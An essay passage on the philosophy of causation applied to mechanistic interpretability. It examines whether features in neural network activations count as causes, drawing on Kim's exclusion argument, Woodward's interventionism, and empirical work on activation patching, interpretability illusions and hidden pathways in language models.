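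Evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody has a complete list of their features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) takes tokens as the features and examines the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token, in four families of open models. These models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token directions had to overlap unless the models ignored most tokens, and the matrices showed that the models do not ignore them. A classical bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that among 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.03 or more. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as it would if the models spread the directions out nearly as well as geometry allows. But tokens are easy to count,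 and this measurement covers only the last step of the network. For concepts inside the network, the evidence comes from dictionary learning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracts a large set of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer and treats each as its own combination of neurons, in a set too large to be a basis.

A weaker form of the reply still holds. Any single feature's direction, such as the one for "spider", can serve as an axis, and in those coordinates the feature is part of the base. But no rotation makes all the features part of the base at once.

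### Candidates for the realizer

To exclude a feature, a lower-level state must fix the feature's value, be distinct from it, and suffice for the output.

| Candidate | Fixes the feature's value? | Suffices for the output? |
|---|---|---|
| A few neurons | Only if the direction lies entirely within them | No |
| All activations at one layer | Yes | Yes, given the later layers' weights |
| Weights and input | Yes, by way of the earlier layers | Yes |
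| Stored floating-point numbers | Yes | Yes, if the hardware works as specified |
| States of the chip | Yes | Yes, barring outside interference |

The first candidate, h1, does not determine f or the output on its own, though people who say that a network is "really just neurons" usually have in mind that candidate or a sum of such candidates. All the neurons of a layer together do determine both, but together they are simply the layer's activations described along one set of axes.

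Kim's argument doesn't need a privileged basis. Its premises about supervenience and sufficiency concern the point that an activation marks, and a rotation changes the numbers that describe the point without moving it. The argument can be run on both f and h1 without contradiction, because the sufficient cause in both cases is the point. But if the whole activation leaves no causal role for "spider", it leaves none for the single neuron at coordinate 512 either. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that neurons are real causes and features are convenient fictions.

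The weights and the prompt also determine the output, but they don't compete with the feature in the way the argument requires. The exclusion premise rules out a second cause that occurs at the same time as the first. The prompt comes earlier and acts through the activations, and if an earlier sufficient cause excluded later ones, the prompt would exclude the activations too. The weights of the later layers are necessary for the output in the way that oxygen is necessary for a match to light. The argument works whether we treat them as background conditions or as part of the realizer.

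A running network stores floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits, and rounding acts on each stored number separately, just as ReLU does. Strictly speaking, this makes the stored coordinates of the residual stream privileged, and only an idealised network that uses exact real numbers is symmetric under rotation. At normal precision the difference is tiny. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated their model, the average rise in error was much smaller than the variation between training runs with different random starting points.

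The coordinates can matter a great deal at low precision. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in 4 bits each, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. The perplexity of a model of the same size, trained with their rotated Adam and modified attention, rose from 13.3 to 13.6. The two models differ in more than their coordinates, so this isn't a clean test of the basis, but the outliers are the likely cause because they stretch the range that the few available values must cover.

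Kim's premise is about physical causes, and the states of the chip are the only candidate realizer that is physical in the ordinary sense. Floating-point numbers are multiply realizable, since the same number can be stored as different patterns of charge in different memory cells or on another manufacturer's hardware.

### Whether the causal work drains away

If the argument excludes "spider" as a cause because the activation suffices for the output, it seems to exclude the activation too, because the state of the chip also suffices. The chip's transistors are made of atoms, and the atoms of particles. At each step the lower state suffices and the higher one is distinct from it, so the argument excludes the higher one. If physics has no lowest level, the argument leaves no causes at all. Philosophers call this problem causal drainage, and Ned Block raised it against Kim as a reason to distrust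 the exclusion argument.

Kim had two answers. The first is that his argument concerns different properties of the same thing. Wanting a peach and the neural state that realizes it both belong to one person, whereas the properties of atoms belong to the person's parts. A whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram weight does. On this view, a feature and an activation do compete, since both are properties of the network's state at one layer, but transistors are parts of the machine and don't compete with either. Causal power therefore doesn't drain below the activation. Blanchard's version of the argument, which sets the particles of a gun against the gun, lets parts exclude wholes, so causal power could drain further down.

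Kim's second answer appeals to identity. If the activation on a given occasion is identical to a state of the chip, there is only one cause, and no causal power drains to a lower level. Different chips can realize the same activation, so he would have to make the identification separately for each kind of hardware. The same answer is available for features. Someone who identifies the activation with the chip's state can hardly object to identifying the amount of "spider" with a component of the activation, and then the feature is no longer excluded as a cause.

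Anyone who claims that activations are causes and features are not must explain why the same argument doesn't also rule out activations in favor of transistors. The best available reason is that the activations at one layer, together with the weights, determine the next layer's activations, except when rounding matters or a memory cell fails. A list of known features determines them much less completely, because it always leaves out part of the activation that later layers may use. This difference is a matter of degree, so it supports preferring the fuller description but doesn't show that features have no effect.

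Williams and colleagues argue more generally against looking for one correct level. They compare networks with biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple activity in one explanation and a mechanism of ion channels in another, and neither level is uniquely the mechanism. Which level matters depends on whether the researcher wants to control an output, predict behaviour on new inputs or detect deception. Kim could accept all of this, because the most useful description need not name an additional cause. But the comparison undercuts the assumption that a lower-level description is automatically more causal. Without that assumption, someone who starts the exclusion argument at neurons has chosen a level that is not special in either the residual stream or the chip.

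## Whether a feature can be changed without changing its realizer

Interventionists can accept that the activation suffices for the output and still call a feature a cause, because they ask only whether changing the feature would change the output. They must define precisely what counts as changing the feature. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner argues that, by Woodward's definitions, nobody can intervene on a supervening variable. If he is right, even a flawless patch is not an intervention on a feature.

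### Four conditions on an intervention

The definitions have to rule out manipulations that make something look like a cause when it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In one, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial then predicts storms without causing them, because the experimenter's choices follow the pressure. In the other, patients take an ineffective drug and recover because of the placebo effect of being treated.

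Woodward's 2003 book excludes both with four conditions. A manipulation I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that for some settings of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path that doesn't go through X.

The placebo experiment violates condition 3, and the barometer experiment violates condition 4. Woodward then defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the set stays fixed, and X can also cause Y through a chain of direct causes.

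### The spider swap, condition by condition

Let X be the amount of "spider" at a middle layer, Y the answer about legs, and I the swap of "spider" for "ant".

1. The swap meets condition 1, because it writes a new amount of "spider" into the activation.
2. It mostly meets condition 2. The amount of "spider" no longer depends on how strongly earlier layers represented a spider, but it is now the amount that "ant" had, which those layers also computed. Clamping "spider" to a fixed number would meet the condition fully. Adding a constant would break it.
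3. It fails condition 3. The swap changes the activation, and later layers compute the answer from the activation. If the feature is distinct from the activation, this path from the swap to the answer does not go through the feature.
4. It fails condition 4. Choosing the replacement animal at random stops the swap from tracking other facts about the prompt, but the swap cannot be independent of the activation, which is itself a cause of the answer.

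The same two failures would occur with any feature and any technique. Let F be a feature and A the activation that realizes it. Baumgartner reasons that if F caused the output, it would be possible to change F independently of every cause of the output that isn't on a path through F. A is such a cause. It affects the output, but not by causing F, because supervenience is not a causal relation. Since F cannot change unless A changes, F doesn't cause the output. Leaving A out of the chosen set of variables doesn't help, because condition 4 covers causes outside the set too.

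This argument has weaker premises than Kim's. It has no premise against overdetermination, so the compatibilist reply about the fist and its knuckles doesn't apply, and A only has to be a cause of the output, not a sufficient one. It still fails if the amount of "spider" is identical to a component of the activation, because the two are then not separate variables and we can't change the amount of "spider" while holding the activation fixed.

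Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion. He thinks science, not philosophical argument, should settle whether higher-level properties have lower-level effects, and he takes the argument as a reason to give up either Woodward's 2003 definitions or the claim that higher-level properties are distinct from what they supervene on. Blanchard extends the argument to all composite objects, which is a problem for interventionists because their own definitions would leave no ordinary object able to cause anything. By the same reasoning, a patch isn't an intervention on the activation either, because it also changes the state of the chip.

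### Two ways of changing too much

A fat-handed intervention changes its target and something else that affects the outcome. If features are distinct from their realizers, every intervention on a feature is fat-handed, because it also changes the realizer. Experimenters, however, usually use the term for a fault in their technique.

Suppose a researcher wants to raise the amount of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the activation (3, 1, 2) from 2.6 to 5. Adding 2.4 of the direction gives (4.44, 2.92, 2). Raising only the first number to 7 gives (7, 1, 2), which also has 5 of the direction. Both edits change the activation, which is the feature's realizer. Suppose the network also stores a second feature along (0.8, −0.6, 0), at right angles to the target. Its amount stays at 1.8 after the first edit but rises to 5 after the second. If the output changes after the second edit, the researcher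 can't tell which feature was responsible.

Better techniques, such as correcting for overlap or holding other features at their original values, can reduce or remove this fault. But when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the researcher still has to choose which ones to protect.

No technique can change the feature without changing the realizer. This seems less damaging because, after the first edit, the activation differs from the original only in the amount of the target direction, so that amount is the only thing left to hold fixed.

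Some philosophers treat a "fat-handed" intervention, one that changes two levels at once, as evidence about how the levels are related. According to Carl Craver's account of mechanisms, a part is relevant to a whole's behaviour if changing either would change the other, as with sodium channels and a neuron's firing. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain such relations without supposing that one level causes changes in the other. For an artificial neural network, this means that if setting one neuron changes the amount of a feature at the same layer, the researcher has learned that the neuron helps to make up the feature, not that it causes it.

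### Exempting the realizer

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. The 2015 version makes an exception for the supervenience base, a smallest set of lower-level variables that determines the higher-level variable X. In Blanchard's account of the revision, condition 3 now allows paths that go through X or its base, and condition 4 no longer requires the intervention to be independent of the base. Researchers also do not need to hold the base fixed when testing whether X is a cause.

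Woodward's main reason for not holding the realizer fixed is that scientists don't control for supervenience bases. Someone who heats a gas to see whether its pressure rises does not try to keep every molecule moving as before. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that requiring a fixed realizer would make every upper-level variable causally inert within interventionism. He proposes instead that an intervention on the upper-level variable changes the realizer at the same time.

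Under the revised conditions, a careful spider swap counts as an intervention, and the amount of "spider" counts as a cause of the answer 8. Baumgartner had considered such an exception and objected that it decides the question by stipulation, because the experiment would have the same result if only the activation caused the answer.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober defend a similar position. They say that researchers testing whether a mental state causes behaviour should hold fixed the common causes of both, but not the mental state's supervenience base. Comparing the same base with and without the mental state would mean imagining something impossible, and they consider the comparison irrelevant. Baumgartner thinks this implies a weaker interventionism, in which the four conditions only determine when the test applies. Where no proper intervention is possible, the weaker theory leaves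 open whether something is a cause. This blocks the argument against features, but it also means the theory doesn't support the claim that features are causes.

### Leaving the realizer out of the model

Polger, Shapiro and Stern propose a different repair, which Blanchard examines. Causal modellers normally assume that a researcher could set each variable in a model to any of its values while holding the others at any of theirs. A model containing both "spider" and the activation violates this assumption, because nobody can set "spider" to zero while holding the activation at a value that contains a lot of "spider". So the two don't belong in one model. If the model contains only "spider" and the answer, and the conditions on interventions cover only variables in the model, the swap is a proper intervention even though it also changes the activation.

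This needs a safeguard, because a model containing only a barometer and a storm would make the barometer a cause of the storm. Polger, Shapiro and Stern therefore also require a model to include any common cause of two of its variables. The model has to include air pressure, which causes both the barometer's reading and the storm. The activation determines the amount of "spider" without causing it, so it is not a common cause of "spider" and the answer, and the rule does not require the model to include it.

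Baumgartner replies that whatever changes "spider" also changes the activation, so every cause of "spider" is a common cause of "spider" and the answer. Woodward responds by counting something as a common cause only if it acts through paths that could be interrupted separately. Someone can jam a barometer without affecting the weather, but nobody can stop a swap from changing "spider" and still let it change the activation in the same way. Blanchard also objects that a model without the activation can't answer Kim's defender, who suspects that "spider" and the answer go together only because both depend on the activation.

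Alexander Gebharter reaches Kim's conclusion through causal Bayes nets, which are graphs whose arrows stand for direct causes and which have to fit the observed probabilities. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, reconstruct his argument in order to answer it. Two rules connect the graph with the probabilities:

- Given the values of its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that isn't its effect.
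- The graph contains no arrow that could go without breaking the first rule.

Gebharter lets arrows stand for supervenience as well as causation. For a network, the graph has an arrow from the activation to "spider" and a chain of arrows from the activation through later layers to the answer. Since the activation fixes the amount of "spider", once you know the activation, you learn nothing more about the answer from that amount. The second rule therefore removes any arrow from "spider" to the answer as unnecessary. In Stern and Eva's version, the argument holds even if the activation is not sufficient for the answer.

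Stern and Eva reply that a missing arrow in one model doesn't show that there is no causal relation. Suppose that birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, and that the two effects cancel exactly. A model with only pills and thrombosis would have no arrow between them, because they are uncorrelated. Adding pregnancy to the model reveals that the pills do cause thrombosis. Stern and Eva therefore argue that a cause needs an arrow in at least one acceptable model, not in all of them, and "spider" has one in the model that leaves out the activation.

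Defenders of Gebharter's view can insist that a model must include anything on which two of its variables depend, whether by causation or by supervenience, so the activation has to go back into it. Without claiming to refute this, Stern and Eva argue that interventionists are free to choose the weaker rule, so the formalism doesn't force them to give up higher-level causes.

They also describe an intermediate rule, under which a model may omit the realizer if, once the higher-level variable's value is known, the realizer provides no further information about the other variables. Total cholesterol fails this test. Someone with 120 units of the kind that promotes heart disease and 80 of the kind that protects against it has a much higher risk than someone with the reverse, although both have a total of 200. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect, because the effect depends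 on which kind goes up. Hilary Putnam's example of a peg passes, because a cube 15/16 of an inch on each side fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, however its atoms are arranged.

Whether a feature's realizer makes a difference can depend on which effect the model includes. Jade, for example, is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Which mineral a piece is made of matters for whether it scratches a steel nail, but not for its price as jewellery if buyers can't tell the two apart.

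In the small same-or-different network, "the first pair differs" passes this test with respect to the answer, because its two realizers, (1, 0) and (0, 1), always lead to the same answer. A direction in a large model's residual stream will almost never pass strictly, because its realizer is the whole activation, which also contains information about the question, and the question affects the answer too. A fairer test would keep the question the same and vary other parts of the activation. Stern and Eva concede that, applied strictly, the rule would also reject many claims in other sciences, such as that productivity affects economic growth, and they suggest that some violations are worse than others.

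### The nervous judge

Suppose a court finds a defendant guilty only if all three of its judges vote to convict. The first judge gets nervous whenever she votes to convict, and nobody tells her the verdict. On one occasion all three vote to convict. Her vote makes her nervous, but the verdict doesn't.

Blanchard uses this case against both repairs. The verdict supervenes on the three votes, so changing it requires changing at least one of them. If the first judge's vote changes, she isn't nervous. Woodward's revised conditions allow the verdict to be changed this way, because her vote belongs to its supervenience base. An intervention on the verdict therefore changes her nervousness, so the verdict counts as a cause of it. Polger, Shapiro and Stern get the same result from a model that contains only the verdict and the nervousness, because her vote changes outside the model.

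Interventionists therefore face a dilemma. If an intervention on a whole must leave its parts unchanged, wholes never cause anything, but if it may change them, effects of only one part wrongly count as effects of the whole. Requiring causes to be proportional to their effects would rule out the verdict as a cause of the first judge's mood, since another judge could change the verdict without affecting that mood. But Woodward and Blanchard both think this requirement would rule out too many ordinary causes.

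Lei Zhong's proposal comes closest to handling the judge case. It decides between two candidate causes by changing one while holding the other fixed. If the first judge's vote is fixed at "convict", the other judges can change the verdict, but she stays nervous. If her vote is fixed at "acquit", the verdict can't change at all. The method therefore correctly implies that the verdict doesn't cause her nervousness. But it fails for a gun and its particles. Fixing the state of every particle also fixes whether the gun fires, so the method implies that the firing doesn't cause the victim's death. Rearranging the particles while holding the firing fixed doesn't change whether the victim dies, so the method also implies that the particles don't cause the death.

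Blanchard leaves the problem open. He thinks the most promising solution would be a principled way to tell when an intervention on a whole is allowed to change its parts.

### The judge's case in a network

The judge's problem can arise in a network with a variable that covers two hidden units. In the same-or-different network with inputs of 0 or 1, the first hidden unit is 1 when the first object has the larger value, and the second is 1 when the second object does. We can add an output that copies only the first hidden unit. The table shows what then happens when the objects in the second pair match.

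| First two hidden units | First pair | Main answer | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | yes | 0 |
| (1, 0) | differs | no | 1 |
| (0, 1) | differs | no | 0 |

To test whether "the first pair differs" causes the extra output, a researcher can start from (0, 0) and patch in (1, 0). The pair now differs, and the extra output changes from 0 to 1. Woodward's revised definition requires only one intervention that changes the output, so under that definition "the first pair differs" is a cause. But patching in (0, 1) also makes the pair differ, and the extra output stays at 0 because only the first unit affects it.

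Zhong's method correctly implies that "the first pair differs" is not a cause of the extra output. With the first unit fixed at 0, changing the second makes the pair differ but doesn't change the extra output. However, fixing both units also fixes whether the pair differs, so the feature can't count as a cause of the main answer under this method either, although both realizers produce that answer.

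A false hypothesis can still have high interchange accuracy. For example, the hypothesis that the extra output is 1 whenever the first pair differs fails only when the two units are copied from a source input with the pair (0, 1). If the source inputs are chosen evenly from the four possible pairs, the hypothesis scores 75%. If half of the source pairs differ, and the first object has the larger value in nine out of ten of those, it scores 95% on the same network. A researcher can catch the error by scoring the patches separately for each realizer. Requiring an exact match, as in causal abstraction, would also rule out the hypothesis.

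Something similar can happen with directions. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 2) and a later layer reads only the second feature, along (0.8, −0.6, 0). Raising the first number to 7 raises the target feature to 5 but also changes what the later layer reads. The edit changes nothing outside the target's supervenience base. Even the second feature belongs to such a base, because its amount and the first number together determine the target's amount. So the revised definition counts the target as a cause of a response that doesn't depend on it. The definition's exception was intended for unavoidable fat-handedness, but it also covers this edit, whose side effect a careful experimenter would avoid.

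When the feature is a direction, an obvious remedy is to count only edits that leave the part of the activation at right angles to it unchanged. Adding 2.4 of the target direction would then correctly show no effect on the later layer. The feature "the first pair differs" has no equivalent remedy, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally close to (0, 0).

### Testing the unwanted routes one by one

Networks make the second half of the dilemma easier to handle, though they don't resolve the dilemma. If an intervention on a feature is allowed to change its realizer, some other part of that change might have produced the effect. In a network, researchers can check for this by saving all the activations from the original and patched runs, listing the ones that differ, and repeating the patch while restoring any of them to its original value. In a brain, they can rarely record every part that changed,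 and they can't rerun the same occasion with one part put back.

Two runs show which unit affects the extra output. Starting from (0, 0), patching only the first unit to 1 changes the output, while patching only the second doesn't. In a similar test, Anthropic's researchers swapped most of a feature but held the lens directions at their original values, and found that most of the swap's effect ran through those directions. Path patching applies the same idea to connections between heads.

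Restoring each number separately in an activation with 4,000 numbers would take 4,000 runs, and restoring every pair would take about 8 million. Even then, the tests would miss effects that depend on three or more numbers. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, so the researcher has to decide which directions count as its parts. A route may be missing from the results only because nobody tried the right direction.

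Restoring some parts and changing others can also put the network into a state that no input produces. In the small network, if a researcher holds the first hidden unit at 1 and also sets the second to 1, the two units are equal. By the definition of the high-level variable, the first pair is then "the same", so with a matching second pair the algorithm's answer is "yes". But the network adds the two units to get a difference of 2, and its output is 0.02, which means "no". This test would count against the algorithm even though it describes the network correctly on every input.

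## Interventions that create states the network never enters

In the same-or-different network, forcing the first two hidden units to 1 led to a wrong answer, but no input produces that state. The network's behavior in a state it never enters can be poor evidence of how it ordinarily works.

### Extreme values and new combinations

Suppose the second pair differs, and a researcher sets the first hidden unit to 200 and the second to 0. The first pair's difference is then a = 200, and the second pair's is b = 1. The output is |200 − 1| − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" because both pairs differ. When both pairs differ, the network is right only if neither difference is more than 199 times the other. With inputs of 0 or 1, the hidden units never exceed 1, so this limit doesn't matter. If 200 were a permitted input, the network would make the same mistake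 without any intervention.

An interchange intervention copies a value from another run, so it can set the unit to 200 only if some input does. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore tie constructive abstraction to what the network does on its actual inputs. But copied values can combine into a state that no input produces. For example, if the hidden state is (1, 0) in one run and (0, 1) in another, copying the first unit from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), even if no input does.

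In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal. Copying coordinates from one natural state into another is guaranteed to give a natural state only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In the same-or-different network, copying the first two units together always gives a natural state because any state of the first pair can occur with any state of the second pair.

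Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models: adding a difference in means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it matters if the altered state activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

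Their example has a layer of four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read this layer, and the network answers "A" if their sum is positive. One of the three computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), which is 0 in all four states. To steer from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

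- (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to "A", but only because the normally silent unit is now 0.5. The other two are 0.
- (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The answer changes to "A" through one of the units that class A normally activates.

Steering works in both cases, but only the second involves a route that the network normally uses. The altered state can also make the network fragile. When Grant and colleagues added a signal from the surrounding context to the first case, it triggered a third answer once it exceeded 0.75, although it normally has to reach at least 1 to do so.

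### A direction that works but is not in use

Suppose a layer has two units, u and w. Unit u is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers never read it. Later layers do read w, but it is 0 on every input. The concept therefore has no effect on the output through this layer. A researcher copies different parts of the state (1, 0), where the concept is present, into the state (−1, 0), where it is absent:

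| What the researcher copies | New state | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| u only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| w only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The amount along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the component along the direction is 0.71 in the source and −0.71 in the base, a difference of 1.41. Adding 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). Unit u differs between the two inputs, and w affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The patch creates a new connection, though it appears to locate the concept in a direction that the network uses.

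Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a real case in the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer's multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately, contributed little to this task. The perceptron computes 3,072 hidden values and then maps them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so the mapping must discard at least three quarters of the dimensions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained a direction in the hidden values to carry the position of the repeated name, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They tested both on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it made the model choose the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the average preference.

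| Patch | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the hidden values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying all the hidden values slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying one direction among them removed nearly half of that preference. Most of that effect depended on the part of the direction that the next step ignores. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing this component's weights with random ones, which cannot contain a learned mechanism for names.

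The residual-stream direction did much better. It kept most of its effect after the part that the Name Mover heads don't respond to was removed, and its overlap with the direction those heads respond to most strongly was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Everything earlier layers contribute at the last position has to pass through the residual stream there, whereas information can bypass the multilayer perceptron.

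Makelov et al. (2023) found illusory directions for facts in GPT2-XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Copying all of the layer's hidden values did almost nothing. They connect this result to a method that changes a fact by slightly editing one layer's weights. Earlier researchers were puzzled that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. If an edit can create a new pathway, its success does not show where the model stored the fact.

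### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist and will be common, but consider them ordinary facts about distributed representations. They focus on a small example from the original paper, a network with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2h2 + h3, which always equals x. Normally, the output comes entirely from the third unit. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third unit.

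Let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. The output is then s − d + h3, and s, d and h3 all equal x on every input. In these coordinates the network adds two copies of the input and subtracts a third, and the supposedly illusory patch replaces one of the copies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda concede that the distinction is artificial in this small network. They say that in a transformer a similar redescription would have to mix the activations of different components, and they think it implausible that every multilayer perceptron between two communicating components contains a pair of representations that exactly cancel.

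Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. Without the part that doesn't affect the output, the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this direction is shorter than length one. They expect rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, yet patching along the rescaled direction gives 5, the full effect. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish good directions from illusory ones in this network, because the output depends on only one direction, so the illusory patch passes too. The test can distinguish them in GPT-2, where the next step can depend on up to 768 directions.

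Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in GPT-2's hidden values changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that a percentage reduction in the preference can mislead. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the behaviour. GPT-2 usually has a much stronger preference, with odds of about 33 to 1, which a 46.7% reduction would lower to about 6 to 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

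For the factual cases, Wu and colleagues object that the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the network return the other prompt's answer, and fail on every other fact. This undermines any claim that the direction represents location, but it also illustrates how easily a search can find a direction that works.

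Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same results. Patching the residual-stream direction changed 70% of choices, and patching the direction in the hidden values changed 4%. The remaining dispute is mainly about what a successful patch is supposed to show. The direction in the hidden values has a weak effect on the model's choice. Since copying all the hidden values doesn't move the choice towards the wrong name, there is no good evidence that this direction is a step the model uses.

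### Distance from natural states

Measuring how far a patched state is from the natural ones does not reliably detect false successes. In the network with hidden units (x, 0, x), copying the third unit's value from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural state, (3, 0, 3). The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer to the natural states, at 2.45 from (2, 0, 2).

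Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same pattern in language models. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, which left the models' choices unchanged, but unusual internal states could activate them. They could then switch the pathways off to see which patches depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" and matching a verb to a singular or plural subject.

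Liu and Chen then measured how often a false success was further from natural activations than a genuine one, a test on which guessing would score 0.5. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so false successes there were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change reverse the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

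Checking what happens after the patch was more successful. This method records the range of each later neuron on ordinary runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the patched run with the neurons kept within those ranges and measures how much support for the answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the added pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It was much less reliable when the pathway used an unusual combination of 128 neurons, each within its own range, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First moving the neurons towards natural combinations helped in most cases, but no variant worked reliably on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

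Methods that search for a direction are especially likely to find these pathways. On the pronoun task, when the added pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. High interchange accuracy in those cases would not have been evidence about the model's own mechanism.

Two tested remedies change what the search optimizes. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for moving the patched activation away from the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On an artificial task, training a rotation with this penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, with interchange accuracy above 99% either way. The rotations trained with the penalty also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding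 a small penalty to the usual objective reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. But the penalty discourages harmless differences as well as harmful ones, and a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

Liu and Chen instead penalize unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on added pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. They have not tested it on larger models. The penalty failed when they prevented the search from using the part of the activation that carried the concept, because at least 92% of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still depended on the added pathways.

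In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on later neurons leaving their usual ranges, except in a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task did. Liu and Chen call these only candidates for false successes because there is no known mechanism to compare them against. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about hidden pathways that push single neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same check to pathways they had added, it caught 80% to 94% of the false successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of neuron values.

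### Two variables that always agree

If researchers allowed only states that some input produces, they would avoid these problems but could no longer separate the effects of variables that always change together. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model in which two variables always have the same value and only one affects the output. Suppose the variables are A and B, and the output copies A. The inputs produce only the states (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output always equals both variables.

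The definition of abstraction in the post requires only that each intervention on the simple model has some matching intervention on the network. An intervention that sets A and B together counts as a match, so a simple model in which B causes the output meets the definition. That model would predict an output of 1 when A is 0 and B is 1, but the network outputs 0.

One reply suggests limiting the explanation to cases where the two variables are equal. The post's author answers that this would make the predictions correct but would not make B the cause. Another reply argues that the problem is more general, because for any finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on a new one. The author agrees, but maintains that the simple model misdescribes the mechanism even on the original inputs.

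A researcher can test whether B causes the output by setting B to 1 while A stays at 0. The output stays at 0, so B is not the cause. No input produces (0, 1), so a rule against unnatural states would forbid this test, which gives the right answer. The correct patch in the three-unit network also creates an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), because the first and third units are otherwise always equal. Each of their values occurs on some input, and only the combination is new. The illusory patch instead sets the second unit, which the output depends on, to 2, although that unit is 0 on every input.

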